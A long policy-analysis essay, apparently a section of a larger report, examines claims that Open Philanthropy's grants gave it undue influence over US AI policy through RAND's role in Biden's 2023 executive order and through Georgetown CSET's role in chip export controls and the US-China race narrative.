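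No one appears to have published before-and-after measurements of players' beliefs from any of these AGI games, or a follow-up on what officials did afterward. At the end of Robot Insurgency, the facilitator asks players to look back on their first response, which could help them learn, but the published results don't include how many changed their minds.

RAND could easily measure whether a game changes players' beliefs. Before the game, it could ask them how likely they think a serious loss of control is, which preparations they would fund and whether they would seek China's help, then repeat the questions afterward and again six months later. It could also give a similar group of officials the same scenario to read for two hours. If the readers changed their minds as much as the players, playing the game would have added little beyond the information in the scenario.

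What officials do after a game also matters to a government, not only what they believe. An official whose estimate of the danger hasn't changed could still write a shutdown plan or arrange a secure telephone line because of the game, while one who leaves badly frightened could do nothing. A follow-up would need to record such actions as well as opinions, and find out whether the official was already planning them before the game.

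## The charge that donors gained undue influence through RAND

On October 30, 2023, six months after Open Philanthropy's first AI gift to RAND, President Biden signed an executive order on the safe development and use of AI. RAND staff had helped with the order, and critics soon linked it to the gift. Technology reporters made the charge first, followed by members of Congress and then officials in the Trump administration. The charge combines several accusations, some with much better evidence than others.

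### RAND's part in the executive order

Biden's order dealt with fraud, discrimination and lost jobs as well as national security. The argument about RAND mostly concerns Section 4, which required companies to report to the government on their most powerful models.

Much of the public account of RAND's role in President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI is secondhand. In September 2024 Ted Cruz, then the senior Republican on the Senate Commerce Committee, described that role in a letter to RAND's president, Jason Matheny (Senate Commerce Committee, 2024). Citing a December 2023 Politico article, Cruz wrote that Matheny had acknowledged days before the order was signed that RAND had assisted the White House. Cruz also wrote that Jeff Alstott and other RAND staff had supplied "substantial" written drafts, mainly for Section 4. A RAND spokesperson described a smaller role, in which RAND made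 initial recommendations for some provisions.

RAND gave a similar answer a year later in Fox News' *Meet the ex-Biden appointee who could be major force* (September 2025), saying that Matheny had "no role" in crafting the order and that its researchers had provided technical expertise and analysis because policymakers asked for it. These accounts could all be true, since a researcher who is asked for technical advice may well send draft paragraphs. They don't show how much of RAND's wording ended up in the order. The drafts could show this, but neither RAND nor the White House appears to have published them.

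Cruz also claimed that the order included all six recommendations a RAND official had made to the Senate. The official, Alstott, had presented them to a Homeland Security subcommittee on September 19, 2023, about six weeks before the order was signed (*Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, 2023).

| Alstott's recommendation | What the order did |
|---|---|
| Make owners of computing clusters with more than 10,000 advanced chips report them, secure them and check who uses them for very large training runs | Made owners report much larger clusters; planned reporting and identity checks for foreign cloud customers |
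| Require protection against theft for models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Made companies report their protections for models above the same threshold, but set no minimum |
| Require independent safety assessments, with power to hold back unsafe models | Made companies report the results of their safety tests, but gave officials no power to block a release |
| Create a safe harbor in which companies and agencies could share safety problems | Created no general equivalent |
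| Require sellers of gene synthesis services and devices to check their customers | Called for customer screening, backed by conditions on federal research funding |
| Require screening of synthetic genetic material for dangerous sequences | Called for screening, backed by the same conditions |

Cruz was therefore roughly right about the subjects, but the order was weaker than the testimony on nearly every one. The closest match is the threshold of 10^26 operations, which may have come from RAND or from other proposals of the time. The order's threshold for computing clusters, 10^20 operations per second, corresponded to roughly 50,000 to 100,000 of Nvidia's leading H100 chips, five to ten times the number Alstott had suggested.

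President Trump revoked the order on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office. The reporting rules had lasted less than 15 months, which limited the effect of any influence RAND had gained over the text. Alondra Nelson of the Center for American Progress defended the order the same day as a guide for agencies in managing AI's risks to safety and rights (*CAP's Alondra Nelson Condemns Dangerous Repeal of AI Executive Order*).

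### Two letters from Congress

The order gave much of the technical work to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which was setting up an AI Safety Institute. On November 2, 2023, NIST staff told the House Science Committee that the agency intended to give AI safety research grants to two outside groups, with no apparent competition or public notice. NIST did not mention the plan at a public meeting later that month or at a briefing for congressional staff in December.

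Six lawmakers, including the committee's Republican chair, Frank Lucas, and its senior Democrat, Zoe Lofgren, complained to NIST on December 14. They did not name the two groups. Politico's *Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* (2023) reports that two anonymous sources identified one of them as RAND. One source was an AI researcher and the other worked on policy for a major technology company, which may have had its own reasons to dislike the choice. NIST replied that it was exploring a competitive process and had decided nothing. RAND did not answer Politico's questions about a partnership.

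The lawmakers also objected to the quality of AI safety research. They wrote that organizations made claims without evidence, produced results that nobody could reproduce and cited work that had not been peer reviewed, according to DailyAI's *Congress concerned about RAND's influence on AI safety body* (2023). Their example was a RAND report on AI and biological attacks. Their bipartisan complaint concerned scientific standards and fair competition. The suggestion that donors were behind the problem came mainly from Politico and its sources.

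Cruz's letter was much more partisan. He treated the order as a plan to control speech and linked RAND's AI work to its government contracts on disinformation. He also called Open Philanthropy "the charitable arm" of companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which is wrong, since its money came mainly from Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. But some of his requests were reasonable. According to the Benton Institute's *Sen Cruz Sounds Alarm Over Industry Role*, he wanted a detailed account of RAND's role in drafting the order and a list of its meetings with federal employees between June and November 2023. RAND does not appear to have published a reply, though one would have answered many of the remaining questions.

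### The accusations and the commercial motive

The strongest version of the charge has four parts: donors chose what RAND studied, donors shaped what it found, RAND hid the connection from the officials it advised, and RAND wrote policy itself rather than only giving advice.

Critics also allege a commercial motive. Politico's *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington* (October 2023) reported that Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic and that Open Philanthropy had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Luke Muehlhauser, who recommended most of the AI gifts to RAND, sat on Anthropic's board. Matheny had just joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a five-member body that helps oversee the company.

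Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that experts funded by Open Philanthropy would promote government licenses for advanced AI that only a few companies could afford. Mike Levine, a spokesperson for Open Philanthropy, replied that rules for frontier models would burden the richest companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Levine also said Muehlhauser had no financial interest in Anthropic. Moskovitz promised to put any returns from his investment in the company into philanthropy and, in 2025, transferred the stake, reportedly worth about $500 million, to a charity, according to the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026).

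Levine's argument works fairly well for the executive order. The order's main threshold was, by Alstott's estimate, several times higher than the computing power used for any model at the time, so small companies had nothing to report. Raji's argument is stronger for licensing, because a company that wanted to catch up would need permission before it could compete. OpenAI's chief executive had publicly supported licenses, but Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed them because they looked "like picking winners". His opposition does not fit a simple account of donors and companies working together.

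### Who chose the subjects

Open Philanthropy made its gifts under a program on AI risk, so it wanted more work on that subject. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had helped write the Biden White House's earlier principles for AI, called the focus on catastrophe "speculative science fiction." He also worried that Congress has little time for technology and might act only once, and that if it acted on distant dangers, it would neglect bias, privacy and other existing problems.

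RAND's spokesperson, Jeffrey Hiday, answered that analysts could discuss catastrophic risks alongside others. Biden's order partly supports his point, since it covered discrimination and jobs as well as frontier models. Congress's record is harder to interpret, because it passed neither a licensing law nor a broad law on the harms that concerned Venkatasubramanian.

The people at RAND had also held these views before the gifts arrived. In 2017, when Matheny worked for the intelligence agencies, he told an effective altruism audience that even people in "fairly junior positions" in government could "wield incredible influence." Alstott had worked on AI at IARPA and in the White House. On April 19, 2023, the month of Open Philanthropy's first AI gift, he emailed a detailed licensing proposal to several members of the Omidyar Network, a group of policy organizations established by eBay's founder.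 He had already shared the proposal with about 40 congressional staff members, so the gift is unlikely to have given him the idea.

The Washington Examiner's article on Matheny's hiring at the White House also noted that donors often support people who already agree with them. Such support can still give wealthy donors more say in policy. Open Philanthropy did not need to tell Matheny what to study if it could choose a president whose priorities it shared and give him money to spend at his discretion. The gifts probably made RAND's AI program grow larger and faster than it would have on government contracts alone.

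Some people inside RAND objected to its new direction. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington* reported that they accused the organization of promoting an effective altruist agenda. Internal complaints don't prove the charge, but they make it harder to dismiss the criticism as coming only from rivals and politicians. Of the four claims, the one about the agenda has the most support, if "chose" means deciding which kinds of work would grow.

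### Biological weapons as a test of independence

If donors had controlled RAND's findings, they would have had an obvious reason to shape its research on biological weapons. Open Philanthropy considered engineered pandemics a grave danger and had given RAND money to study biosecurity. Alstott had told the Senate that existing models could already help people without state backing carry out attacks "that would cause pandemics." A RAND experiment that confirmed this would have pleased Open Philanthropy and supported Alstott's testimony.

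RAND published a report of preliminary results in October 2023. Its researchers, Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest, wrote that language models had not produced explicit instructions for making a biological weapon but had offered guidance that "could assist in the planning and execution of a biological attack." The report, which the House lawmakers cited in their December letter, did not show that a would-be attacker would do better with a model than with a search engine.

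The full study, published in January 2024 as *The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, made that comparison. Teams of three played attackers in four scenarios, including one about a doomsday cult. Some teams could use only the internet, and others could also use one of two language models. Each person had up to 80 hours over seven weeks to work on their team's plan. Experts then scored the plans on a nine-point scale for how likely they were to work.

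Mouton and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between plans written with and without a model. The models gave some worrying answers, but most of the information in them was already easy to find online. The researchers concluded that the models of the time could not usefully help plan such an attack. They warned that they had not measured how far the models were from being useful, and recommended further monitoring.

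The result counts against a dramatic benefit from the models, but the experiment was too small to rule out a moderate one. Suppose, for illustration, that eight teams had a model and four did not. Their average scores would have to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to be statistically significant at the usual 5 percent level. If models really raised scores by one standard deviation, a large effect, an experiment of that size would miss it about two times in three.

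The result is, however, quite strong evidence about donors. RAND published a finding that made its benefactor's fear look less urgent and fit poorly with its own official's testimony four months earlier. Alstott had said that models could assist an attacker, a weaker claim than that they made success more likely, but few senators would have noticed the difference. The finding also came too late to affect the executive order, which Biden had signed three months earlier.

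RAND's later work was more alarming. In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argued that earlier safety assessments had underestimated the danger. They thought that much of the hands-on skill needed to make biological weapons could be written down, though many assessors believed it could not. They put questions to three models released in 2024 and judged that the models could guide a user through a technically demanding task in recreating a virus.

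The models had improved considerably since then, so the change of conclusion does not suggest that donors interfered. But Brent and McKelvey, whose paper RAND published as a perspective, judged the models' answers themselves and did not compare people working with and without a model. The finding closer to the donor's concerns therefore came from the weaker study design, and a skeptical official would be right to want the 2024 experiment repeated with newer models and more teams.

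RAND replies that it has strict guidelines to keep funders from influencing its analysis. One unwelcome result cannot prove that the guidelines always work. Donors could also influence findings indirectly, for example if researchers hoped for another grant or if RAND mainly hired people who already expected AI to be dangerous. But nobody has produced a case in which a donor changed a RAND conclusion about AI, and the best available test is evidence against donor influence.

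### What RAND disclosed

Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures posted public notices of the gifts. Anthropic also announced Matheny's place on its trust. RAND said it had reviewed the position for conflicts of interest and called Matheny a "financially disinterested trustee."

The officials RAND advised were given less information. Alstott's written testimony includes a standard note about RAND's commitment to disclose who paid for published research. The note adds that testimony is not a research publication, and Alstott did not name Open Philanthropy anywhere in the document. A senator with a reason to look could have found the gifts online.

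The licensing proposal is the most awkward case for RAND. In the April email, Alstott stressed that the proposal was "not a RAND report" and asked recipients to keep the document and its attribution "off the public internet." Hiday said this was because the proposal was not yet final. People often circulate drafts privately, and Matheny later recommended licensing openly, before a House committee and in the *Washington Post*. But the draft went to 40 congressional offices and could influence them while the public had no chance to respond.

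David Skaggs, a former Democratic congressman who had chaired the board of the Office of Congressional Ethics, wanted full disclosure of where Open Philanthropy's congressional fellows came from. RAND could easily apply the same rule to testimony and private proposals by adding a sentence that names the main donors to the program responsible. The accusation that RAND hid its donors is mostly wrong, but RAND could have made the connection between those donors and its work much easier to see.

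### Advising and drafting

Think tanks often give officials suggested wording, and the White House could reject anything RAND sent. The order left out mandatory independent assessments and the power to hold back models, two of the most important requests in Alstott's testimony, which suggests that the White House made its own choices. But RAND's private drafts may have asked for less than the testimony did, in which case the White House could have copied them closely.

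American tax law limits how much a charity like RAND may lobby for legislation. An executive order is not legislation, so helping to draft one is legally safer than promoting a bill. The licensing plan carried more legal risk because Alstott wanted Congress to pass it. However, a charity may do some lobbying, and there is no public finding that RAND exceeded the limits.

The personal connections are a better reason for concern. Matheny and Alstott had both worked in the Biden White House, which helped them understand what officials could use and probably gave them access that other researchers lacked. Critics of catastrophic-risk research could publish their objections, but they may not have known that someone was preparing a text. RAND could have reduced the problem by publishing its recommendations when it sent them, unless the White House had asked for confidentiality.

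The evidence shows that a small group with shared views worked closely on a rule in private, but not that RAND took over a decision belonging to elected officials. The private work is fair to criticize even if the rule was sensible. Some of the rule's substance has since gained Republican support. Fortune (2026) reported in May that the Trump administration's Center for AI Standards and Innovation had arranged to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release. An order that Trump signed soon afterward provided for voluntary national security testing of the most powerful models, according to *AFPI Responds to New AI EO* (Mahmood, 2026).

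### The attacks of 2025 and 2026

The dispute grew more personal after Trump returned to office. In the September 2025 Fox News report, an unnamed former Defense Department official accused Matheny of "inserting personnel" who shared a "doomer" outlook into government and its contractors. RAND replied that Matheny valued a wide range of views and wanted to encourage talented young people to enter public service. It also said existential threat was "not the lens" through which it approached AI, and pointed to its work on parts of Trump's AI plan, including secure data centers and energy.

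Two months later David Sacks, then Trump's adviser on AI, attacked what he called the "Doomer Industrial Complex." *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) reported Sacks's claim that a few effective altruist billionaires had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. Sacks relied on research by Nirit Weiss-Blatt, who had traced much of the funding for hundreds of groups to a small circle of donors, of which Open Philanthropy was the largest. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work on risks that leaders across the political spectrum recognized.

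Sacks cited a survey in which 83 percent of people in China thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms, compared with 39 percent in the United States. The gap could have many causes, and the survey did not measure the effect of donations. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out that most people worry about cheating, bias and losing their jobs, which are not the fears these donors mainly pay to study. Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts to RAND would make up only about 3 percent of the $1 billion.

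In September 2026 the Pentagon joined the criticism of effective altruism. Leaders of AI companies had called for slower development, and Trump dismissed fears of an AI takeover as a hoax. The Defense Department then posted the slogan "Americanism, not effective altruism", according to *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026). Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, called the ideology behind AI safety "pretty dystopian." *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth accused the movement of trying to "strong arm" the military. Critics told Fortune that the campaign was a distraction from growing public concern about AI.

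The remarks Scribner and Forlini reported were about the movement and AI companies, and did not mention RAND. No AI-related penalty against RAND appears to have followed by early December 2026. The administration was much tougher on Anthropic. It labeled the company a supply chain risk earlier that year, and the label stood until a federal judge ruled for Anthropic in August, according to PBS News' *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026).

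In July 2026 the Pentagon placed a large order with RAND's National Defense Research Institute, which suggests that the earlier attacks on Matheny had not ended the relationship. GovConWire's *RAND NDRI Lands $452M WHS Task Order for Defense Research & Analysis* reports that the contract could reach $985.6 million if the department uses all its options. But the Pentagon placed the order two months before its slogan, and the notice reprinted in ClearanceJobs' *Contracts Valued at $7.5 Million and Above* shows that the department committed no money at the time. The Pentagon could still cut its spending on RAND without announcing a punishment.

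The department did cancel one RAND project, a five-year study of its efforts to prevent violence in the armed forces, according to IBTimes UK's *Hegseth's Pentagon Loses Over 40% of Sexual Violence Prevention HQ Staff* (2026). The cancellation came amid deep staff losses in the Pentagon's violence prevention headquarters. The article does not connect the cancellation to AI or effective altruism.

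### Influence by companies and contractors

Others in Washington use the same methods as donors who worry about AI. *Playing Both Sides* (Winters 2022) described how the philanthropy of Eric Schmidt, a former Google chief executive with large investments in AI, had indirectly paid people working in the White House science office. Venkatasubramanian thought Open Philanthropy was following "the same playbook."

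Companies can also influence policy without think tanks. *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg played key roles in persuading Trump not to sign a planned order on AI in May 2026. Unlike RAND, which needed officials to ask for its help, they could speak to the president. The same month, the Revolving Door Project's *PCAST is Another Lever of Corporate Influence* (2026) criticized Trump for filling his science council, which Sacks co-chairs, with billionaires and technology executives and appointing only one scientist.

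Defense contractors have long combined money with personal connections. POGO's *How DOD Insiders Opened Doors for a Firm Selling 'Predictive' AI* described how retired generals and former defense officials helped the company Rhombus sell AI tools to the military, although the tools did not always work as advertised. Contractors also donate to the think tanks that advise their customers. In *Big Ideas and Big Money* (2025), Ben Freeman and Nick Cleveland-Stout of the Quincy Institute counted more than $34.7 million in gifts from the top 100 defense companies to 50 leading American think tanks over five years.

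Open Philanthropy gave RAND nearly that much, $32 million, for AI work in about two years. The contractors' true total is probably higher, because many think tanks do not disclose their donors. Even so, the comparison weakens the defense that safety donors are minor players. AI risk is a much smaller field than defense policy, so one funder could support a large share of the experts officials were likely to consult.

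A contractor that pays for a study of missiles may profit by selling more of them. Moskovitz says he will not profit from Anthropic, and Open Philanthropy's staff appear to believe what they say about AI. Sincere donors may be less likely to distort a finding for money, but they can be just as determined to promote a cause, and more confident that doing so is right. Contractors and sincere donors should therefore face the same safeguards, including disclosure to the officials who receive the advice and enough funding from other sources that experts are free to disagree.

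Remco Zwetsloot, a co-founder of the Horizon Institute, said agencies would ideally have their own permanent experts, partly so that corporate lobbyists could not overpower them. Officials with that expertise could have judged Alstott's proposals for themselves and sought out his critics. Cutting off philanthropic money without hiring such experts would leave agencies more dependent on the companies they are supposed to oversee.

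## Georgetown's CSET and the US-China competition narrative

Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) got nearly all its early money from Open Philanthropy, whereas RAND had worked for the Pentagon for decades before Open Philanthropy began funding its AI research. Critics therefore find it easier to attribute CSET's work to the donor than RAND's. They mainly complain that CSET encouraged the US government to see AI as a race with China, although many people in AI safety fear such a race.

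### The founding grant

In January 2019 Open Philanthropy recommended $55 million over five years to start CSET. Georgetown University described it as the largest American center for AI and policy. Its first director, Jason Matheny, now runs RAND. Several founding team members came from security agencies. William Hannas had analyzed Chinese science and technology for the CIA, and Dewey Murdick had worked at the Department of Homeland Security and IARPA, the intelligence research agency. Helen Toner had worked at Open Philanthropy and then studied China's AI industry in Beijing.

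Open Philanthropy gave another $8 million in January 2021 and $38.9 million that August. The three grants total about $102 million, more than three times Open Philanthropy's known AI gifts to RAND. CSET put the August 2021 grant at $42 million, and neither organization has explained the difference. Other donors gave much less. The Hewlett Foundation's *Georgetown University*, for example, lists a $3 million grant in 2022 for research on AI and cybersecurity.

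Open Philanthropy, a funder worried about AI risk, explained why it backed a center on national security and China in *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It expected governments to make large decisions about AI and wanted them to have good advice. It thought national security officials paid too much attention to technological superiority, which is "not synonymous with security" because a country can be ahead and still cause an accident. It was also concerned that pursuing superiority single-mindedly could increase the risk of accidents, arms races, and crises in which each side feels it must strike first. Open Philanthropy took much of this argument from *Technology Roulette*, a CNAS report by Richard Danzig, a former Navy secretary, and had paid for outreach about that report.

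CSET was supposed to make officials less fixated on staying ahead. To do this, it needed people whom security officials would listen to, and it had to study the countries those officials cared about. Another of its stated goals was to prepare staff and students for "key roles within the policy community". CSET researchers later took government jobs, as the grant had intended.

Open Philanthropy listed several ways the grant could fail, including that CSET's advice might come too early to be useful, or might draw attention to AI and bring on harmful regulation. It also said it would have to reconsider its support if Matheny left. Matheny left for the White House in 2021, and it made the August grant anyway. Open Philanthropy did not list the possibility that CSET alumni would make a larger American lead the goal of policy.

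Jordan Schneider, who hosts the podcast ChinaTalk, thinks CSET exists only because of Matheny. In ChinaTalk's *Helen Toner Takes the Reins at CSET* (2025), he recalled that CSET's funders had not been thinking about China's growing strength in AI, and that some people worried that even discussing it would speed up a race. He said the funders had to be convinced by someone they trusted. His account fits Open Philanthropy's stated reasons for funding CSET and makes it unlikely that the donors set out to promote a contest with China.

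### The accusation

Jacobin's *Effective Altruists Are Stoking Tensions With China* (2024) made the strongest version of the charge. The article said the Biden administration's October 2022 restrictions on selling advanced computer chips and chipmaking equipment to China "gave every indication of being carefully directed" by CSET, because officials in a position to shape them had called for such measures while at the center.

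After the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, the same critic argued in *DeepSeek vs Deep State* (Davis, 2025) that CSET's circle had bet on computing power, and that the controls had pushed Chinese developers to find more efficient methods. Investors who made the same bet lost money when Nvidia's share price fell, while the policy advisers kept their jobs.

Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, is one of the most detailed criticisms of the race narrative, which it covered more than export controls. It traced the idea of an AI race with China mainly to technology companies, but also named CSET and RAND among the organizations that appeared to have shaped the Biden administration's thinking. Transformer disclosed that its main funder is Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy). Coefficient Giving has also funded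 CSET.

Some conservatives accuse the movement of the opposite. Erwin's *‘Effective Altruists’ Want China To Win The AI Race* compares its members to hippies who wanted to destroy America's nuclear weapons during the Cold War.

### From chip research to export controls

CSET began in 2019 by studying what AI progress depends on, including talent, data and computing power. Its research on computing power concentrated on the machines that make chips. In a September 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice organization with roots in effective altruism, Toner explained that an export control's usefulness depends on what the buyer will do instead. Banning light bulb sales to a country would be pointless, because it could buy them elsewhere. But only one company, in the Netherlands, makes the most advanced lithography machines, which print circuits onto chips. American companies also make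 most of the software for designing chips.

A memo listed by CSET identified these "chokepoints" for limiting China's access to chipmaking equipment. In Toner's view, controls on equipment would slow China's efforts to make its own chips and so keep it dependent on American ones.

Ben Buchanan, a CSET fellow, argued in *Foreign Affairs* in the summer of 2020 that American strategy should focus less on data and more on computing power. Researchers had recently found that models improved predictably as developers used more computing power. In ChinaTalk's *Ben Buchanan on AI and Cyber*, Buchanan recalled that he was one of a small group who arrived at the White House in 2021 already convinced of its importance, and that many of them had written about the idea in 2019 and 2020. The others included Tarun Chhabra and Saif Khan, both from CSET, and Chris McGuire, who had been research director at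 the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence.

The best independent account of what followed is the Carnegie Endowment's (2026) study of Biden's China strategy, which draws on interviews with officials. Matheny had a senior post that covered technology policy at home and abroad. Chhabra ran the technology team at the National Security Council (NSC), which became "a central driver" of the controls. McGuire, Chhabra and the NSC's economics staff looked for chokepoints in the chip supply chain and for legal ways to use them.

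Advocates of the controls wanted to act early because they expected the effects to compound. Suppose two countries start with equal computing power. One increases its supply fourfold each year, while controls limit the other to a threefold increase. After five years, the first country has about 4.2 times as much as the second. If the controls begin two years later, it has only about 2.4 times as much at the same point.

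Cabinet-level officials approved the team's general approach by the summer of 2021, and a first plan was ready late that year, but it then stalled. The Treasury thought China would catch up anyway and that the United States would have more leverage if Chinese AI ran on American technology. The Commerce Department and the trade representative also had doubts. Chipmakers such as Nvidia lobbied hard against it, in what one NSC official described as a "scorched-earth campaign". The Pentagon, the State Department and the Energy Department sided with the NSC, and Biden eventually did too.

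China's angry response to House Speaker Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan in August 2022 affected the timing of the export controls. One official told Carnegie that it "enabled us to pull the trigger". Later that month the government privately told Nvidia about restrictions on its best AI chips, and on October 7 it announced the full controls, which covered advanced chips, the means of manufacturing them, and supercomputers. A year later the administration extended the limits to many more kinds of chip.

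### What the accounts establish

According to both Carnegie's study and the officials' own recollections, CSET alumni held important jobs and arrived wanting to restrict China's access to computing power, and their office drove the policy. This evidence is stronger than the evidence for RAND's part in Biden's AI order.

Neither account shows that CSET "directed" anything. The alumni no longer worked there, and their superiors could have refused, as some of their colleagues wanted. A draft of the rule or an internal memo might show whether officials borrowed from CSET's papers, but none appears to be public. There is also no sign that Open Philanthropy asked for export controls, in its grant to CSET or afterward.

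Some critics have counted too many people as architects of the policy. Davis named Emily Weinstein as one, partly because Weinstein later worked at the Commerce Department. But according to Schneider (2022), Weinstein was still a research fellow at CSET a month after the controls came out, and was discussing a paper with Tim Hwang on whether the government's goals for export controls were clear. Weinstein may have influenced later versions of the controls from inside the government, but not the first one.

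The controls also only partly match CSET's published research. The research supported the equipment controls, but Toner considers the chip controls more debatable. The two can work against each other, because limits on equipment are meant to keep China buying American chips, while limits on chips stop it from buying the best ones and give it more reason to make its own. The Treasury made much the same point about dependence when it argued against the NSC.

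Toner's distinction is fair to CSET's supply chain researchers, but the center still had some connection to the chip controls. Buchanan argued that computing power was important while he was at CSET, and later wanted the controls to be as aggressive as possible. The equipment controls, which were closest to CSET's research, turned out to be the weaker half. Schneider told Buchanan that exports of chipmaking equipment to China had doubled after the rules took effect, and Toner thinks the government has not enforced them very well.

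### A rivalry older than CSET

The story of an AI race began before CSET did, as the dates show.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 2017 | China publishes a plan to lead the world in AI by 2030; American defense circles take alarm |
| 2018 | The Trump administration acts against the Chinese company ZTE; Congress creates the AI commission |
| January 2019 | Open Philanthropy makes the founding grant |
| 2019–2020 | CSET researchers publish on chipmaking equipment and computing power |
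| 2021 | CSET alumni join the White House; the AI commission publishes its final report |
| October 2022 | The Biden administration announces the controls |
| November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT |

Toner told ChinaTalk that when she started in the field, around 2017, people in AI would give technical reasons why there was no race, and security officials ignored them. Those officials already organized their work around competition with China, and AI was one part of it. Chhabra said in ChinaTalk's *Tarun Chhabra on the Stakes of AI Competition* that after the first Trump administration moved against ZTE and Huawei, Chinese leaders had good reason not to rely on American technology, whatever Biden did later. Both have an interest in playing down CSET's part in the competition narrative, but the dates support their accounts.

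Companies also invoked competition with China early on. According to Transformer, Sam Altman of OpenAI told intelligence officials in 2017 that China had begun an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions in government money. One official later concluded that this was a sales pitch. In 2018 Mark Zuckerberg warned senators that restrictions on American companies could let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defense contractors used the same argument to ask for a bigger military AI budget.

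The AI commission, chaired by former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, spread the message more officially. In its 2021 report, the commission warned about China's progress and called for much more defense spending on AI and tighter controls on chipmaking equipment. Matheny was a commissioner while running CSET, which weakens the commission's value as evidence that the idea originated outside the center, though it is sometimes cited as proof of that. The commission's support for equipment controls may partly reflect CSET's research, but its general alarm about China had many other sources, including the technology executives among its members.

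Companies disagreed on policy, however. Firms that used the race with China to argue against regulation had little reason to support chip controls that would leave them with fewer customers, and Nvidia fought the controls. Anthropic supports strict controls, and Chhabra, who helped create the existing ones, now leads its national security policy.

### Corrections, accidents and safety

Some of CSET's early work made China look less formidable. In 2019 people in Washington were saying that the Chinese government spent tens of billions of dollars a year on AI research. That December, the CSET memo *Chinese Public AI R&D Spending* gave a provisional estimate of a few billion dollars for 2018. Its publication suggests that CSET was not trying to promote an AI race.

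Toner also disputed the narrative in public. She and Elsa Kania, a specialist on the Chinese military, discussed its problems in the Future of Life Institute's *Beyond the Arms Race Narrative*. In 2025 Toner still preferred to speak of competition rather than a race, because a race has a finish line and whoever crosses it second gets nothing. AI might work that way if the first system able to improve itself left everyone else behind, but it might also spread gradually through many uses with no clear winner. Wiblin, who interviewed Toner for 80,000 Hours, quotes her as calling it "a pretty risky proposition" to assume that the winner takes all, because that makes some dangerous trade-offs look obviously right.

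CSET has also written directly about AI safety. In 2021 it published *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, a series of introductions for policymakers, and *AI Accidents: An Emerging Threat*, which used realistic scenarios to explain how systems could fail and recommended sharing information about incidents and investing in safety research and testing. These papers were close to what Open Philanthropy had hoped for in 2019. More recently, CSET published a guide to policies for reducing biological risks from AI, and in July 2025 it held a workshop on whether AI could automate AI research.

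Advanced AI has not been CSET's main subject. Toner, by then its interim director, told ChinaTalk that most of the staff were not "AGI-pilled", meaning convinced that AGI is close, though she hoped to do more work on frontier models. She listed an analysis of about 2,800 AI contracts from the Chinese military and a study of how the Pentagon adopts AI among the center's best recent research. A donor who firmly directed CSET's agenda would probably have asked for more work on the risk of humans losing control of AI.

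CSET's researchers also disagree with one another. In December 2024, a month before DeepSeek's breakthrough, Jack Corrigan warned against relying on AI that needs enormous computing power, because doing so could leave the United States open to "technological surprise from competitors like China". Davis, who quoted the warning, dismissed it as a late attempt by CSET to hedge. But Davis also noted that Corrigan had been arguing for more attention to talent since 2021, so the warning looks more like real disagreement.

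### Narrative, knowledge and safety

CSET could not have started the race narrative, and companies with far more money and better access to politicians have done more to spread it. CSET probably had more influence on what people thought the competition was about. Before 2020, much of the American discussion concerned data, where people assumed China had an advantage. Buchanan and his colleagues helped shift the focus to computing power, where the United States was ahead and could act. They persuaded the government to restrict AI chips before ChatGPT made the subject popular. Without them, the Pentagon and the AI commission might well have secured some controls on equipment, but it is hard to see who else would have pressed for chip controls so early.

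That argument also made a lead over China central to policy. In a September 2022 speech, Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said the United States must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in certain technologies, including advanced chips. Kevin Wolf, an export control lawyer, told ChinaTalk that the speech was the administration's first clear rationale for controlling technology because of its strategic value rather than its use in particular weapons. Open Philanthropy had warned against pursuing technological superiority for its own sake. Three years later, people from the center it founded were helping to carry out a policy that came close to that.

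Officials publicly explained the chip controls partly by saying that China could use the chips to model nuclear explosions and design weapons. Chhabra acknowledged in 2025 that this was true, but said such work needed too few chips for the controls to make much difference. Language model development was already "a big focus", he said, but weapons were easier for people to understand. Buchanan maintains that the controls made sense without any assumptions about AGI. Either way, the public had little chance in 2022 to debate whether the United States should race to build more powerful AI.

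David Sacks, as Trump's AI adviser, later used the competition narrative to support selling chips to China, describing winning as having the world run on American technology. In December 2025 Trump said he would approve sales of Nvidia's H200 chips to China, which Sullivan called "nuts", according to Brookings. Davis had worried that CSET's network would survive the change of president and keep its power. Some of its members did keep their jobs for a time, but they could not stop Trump from loosening the export controls they were best known for. In Congress, by contrast, a House committee advanced several export control bills in April 2026, according to Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026).

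The narrative has also made cooperation harder. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, was in Shanghai in 2025 when the Trump administration declared a race for global dominance at the start of its AI plan. Transformer reports that a Chinese participant at one meeting said this made it very hard for people in China to argue for safety guardrails. However, the plan's emphasis on exporting American technology owed more to David Sacks and the industry than to CSET.

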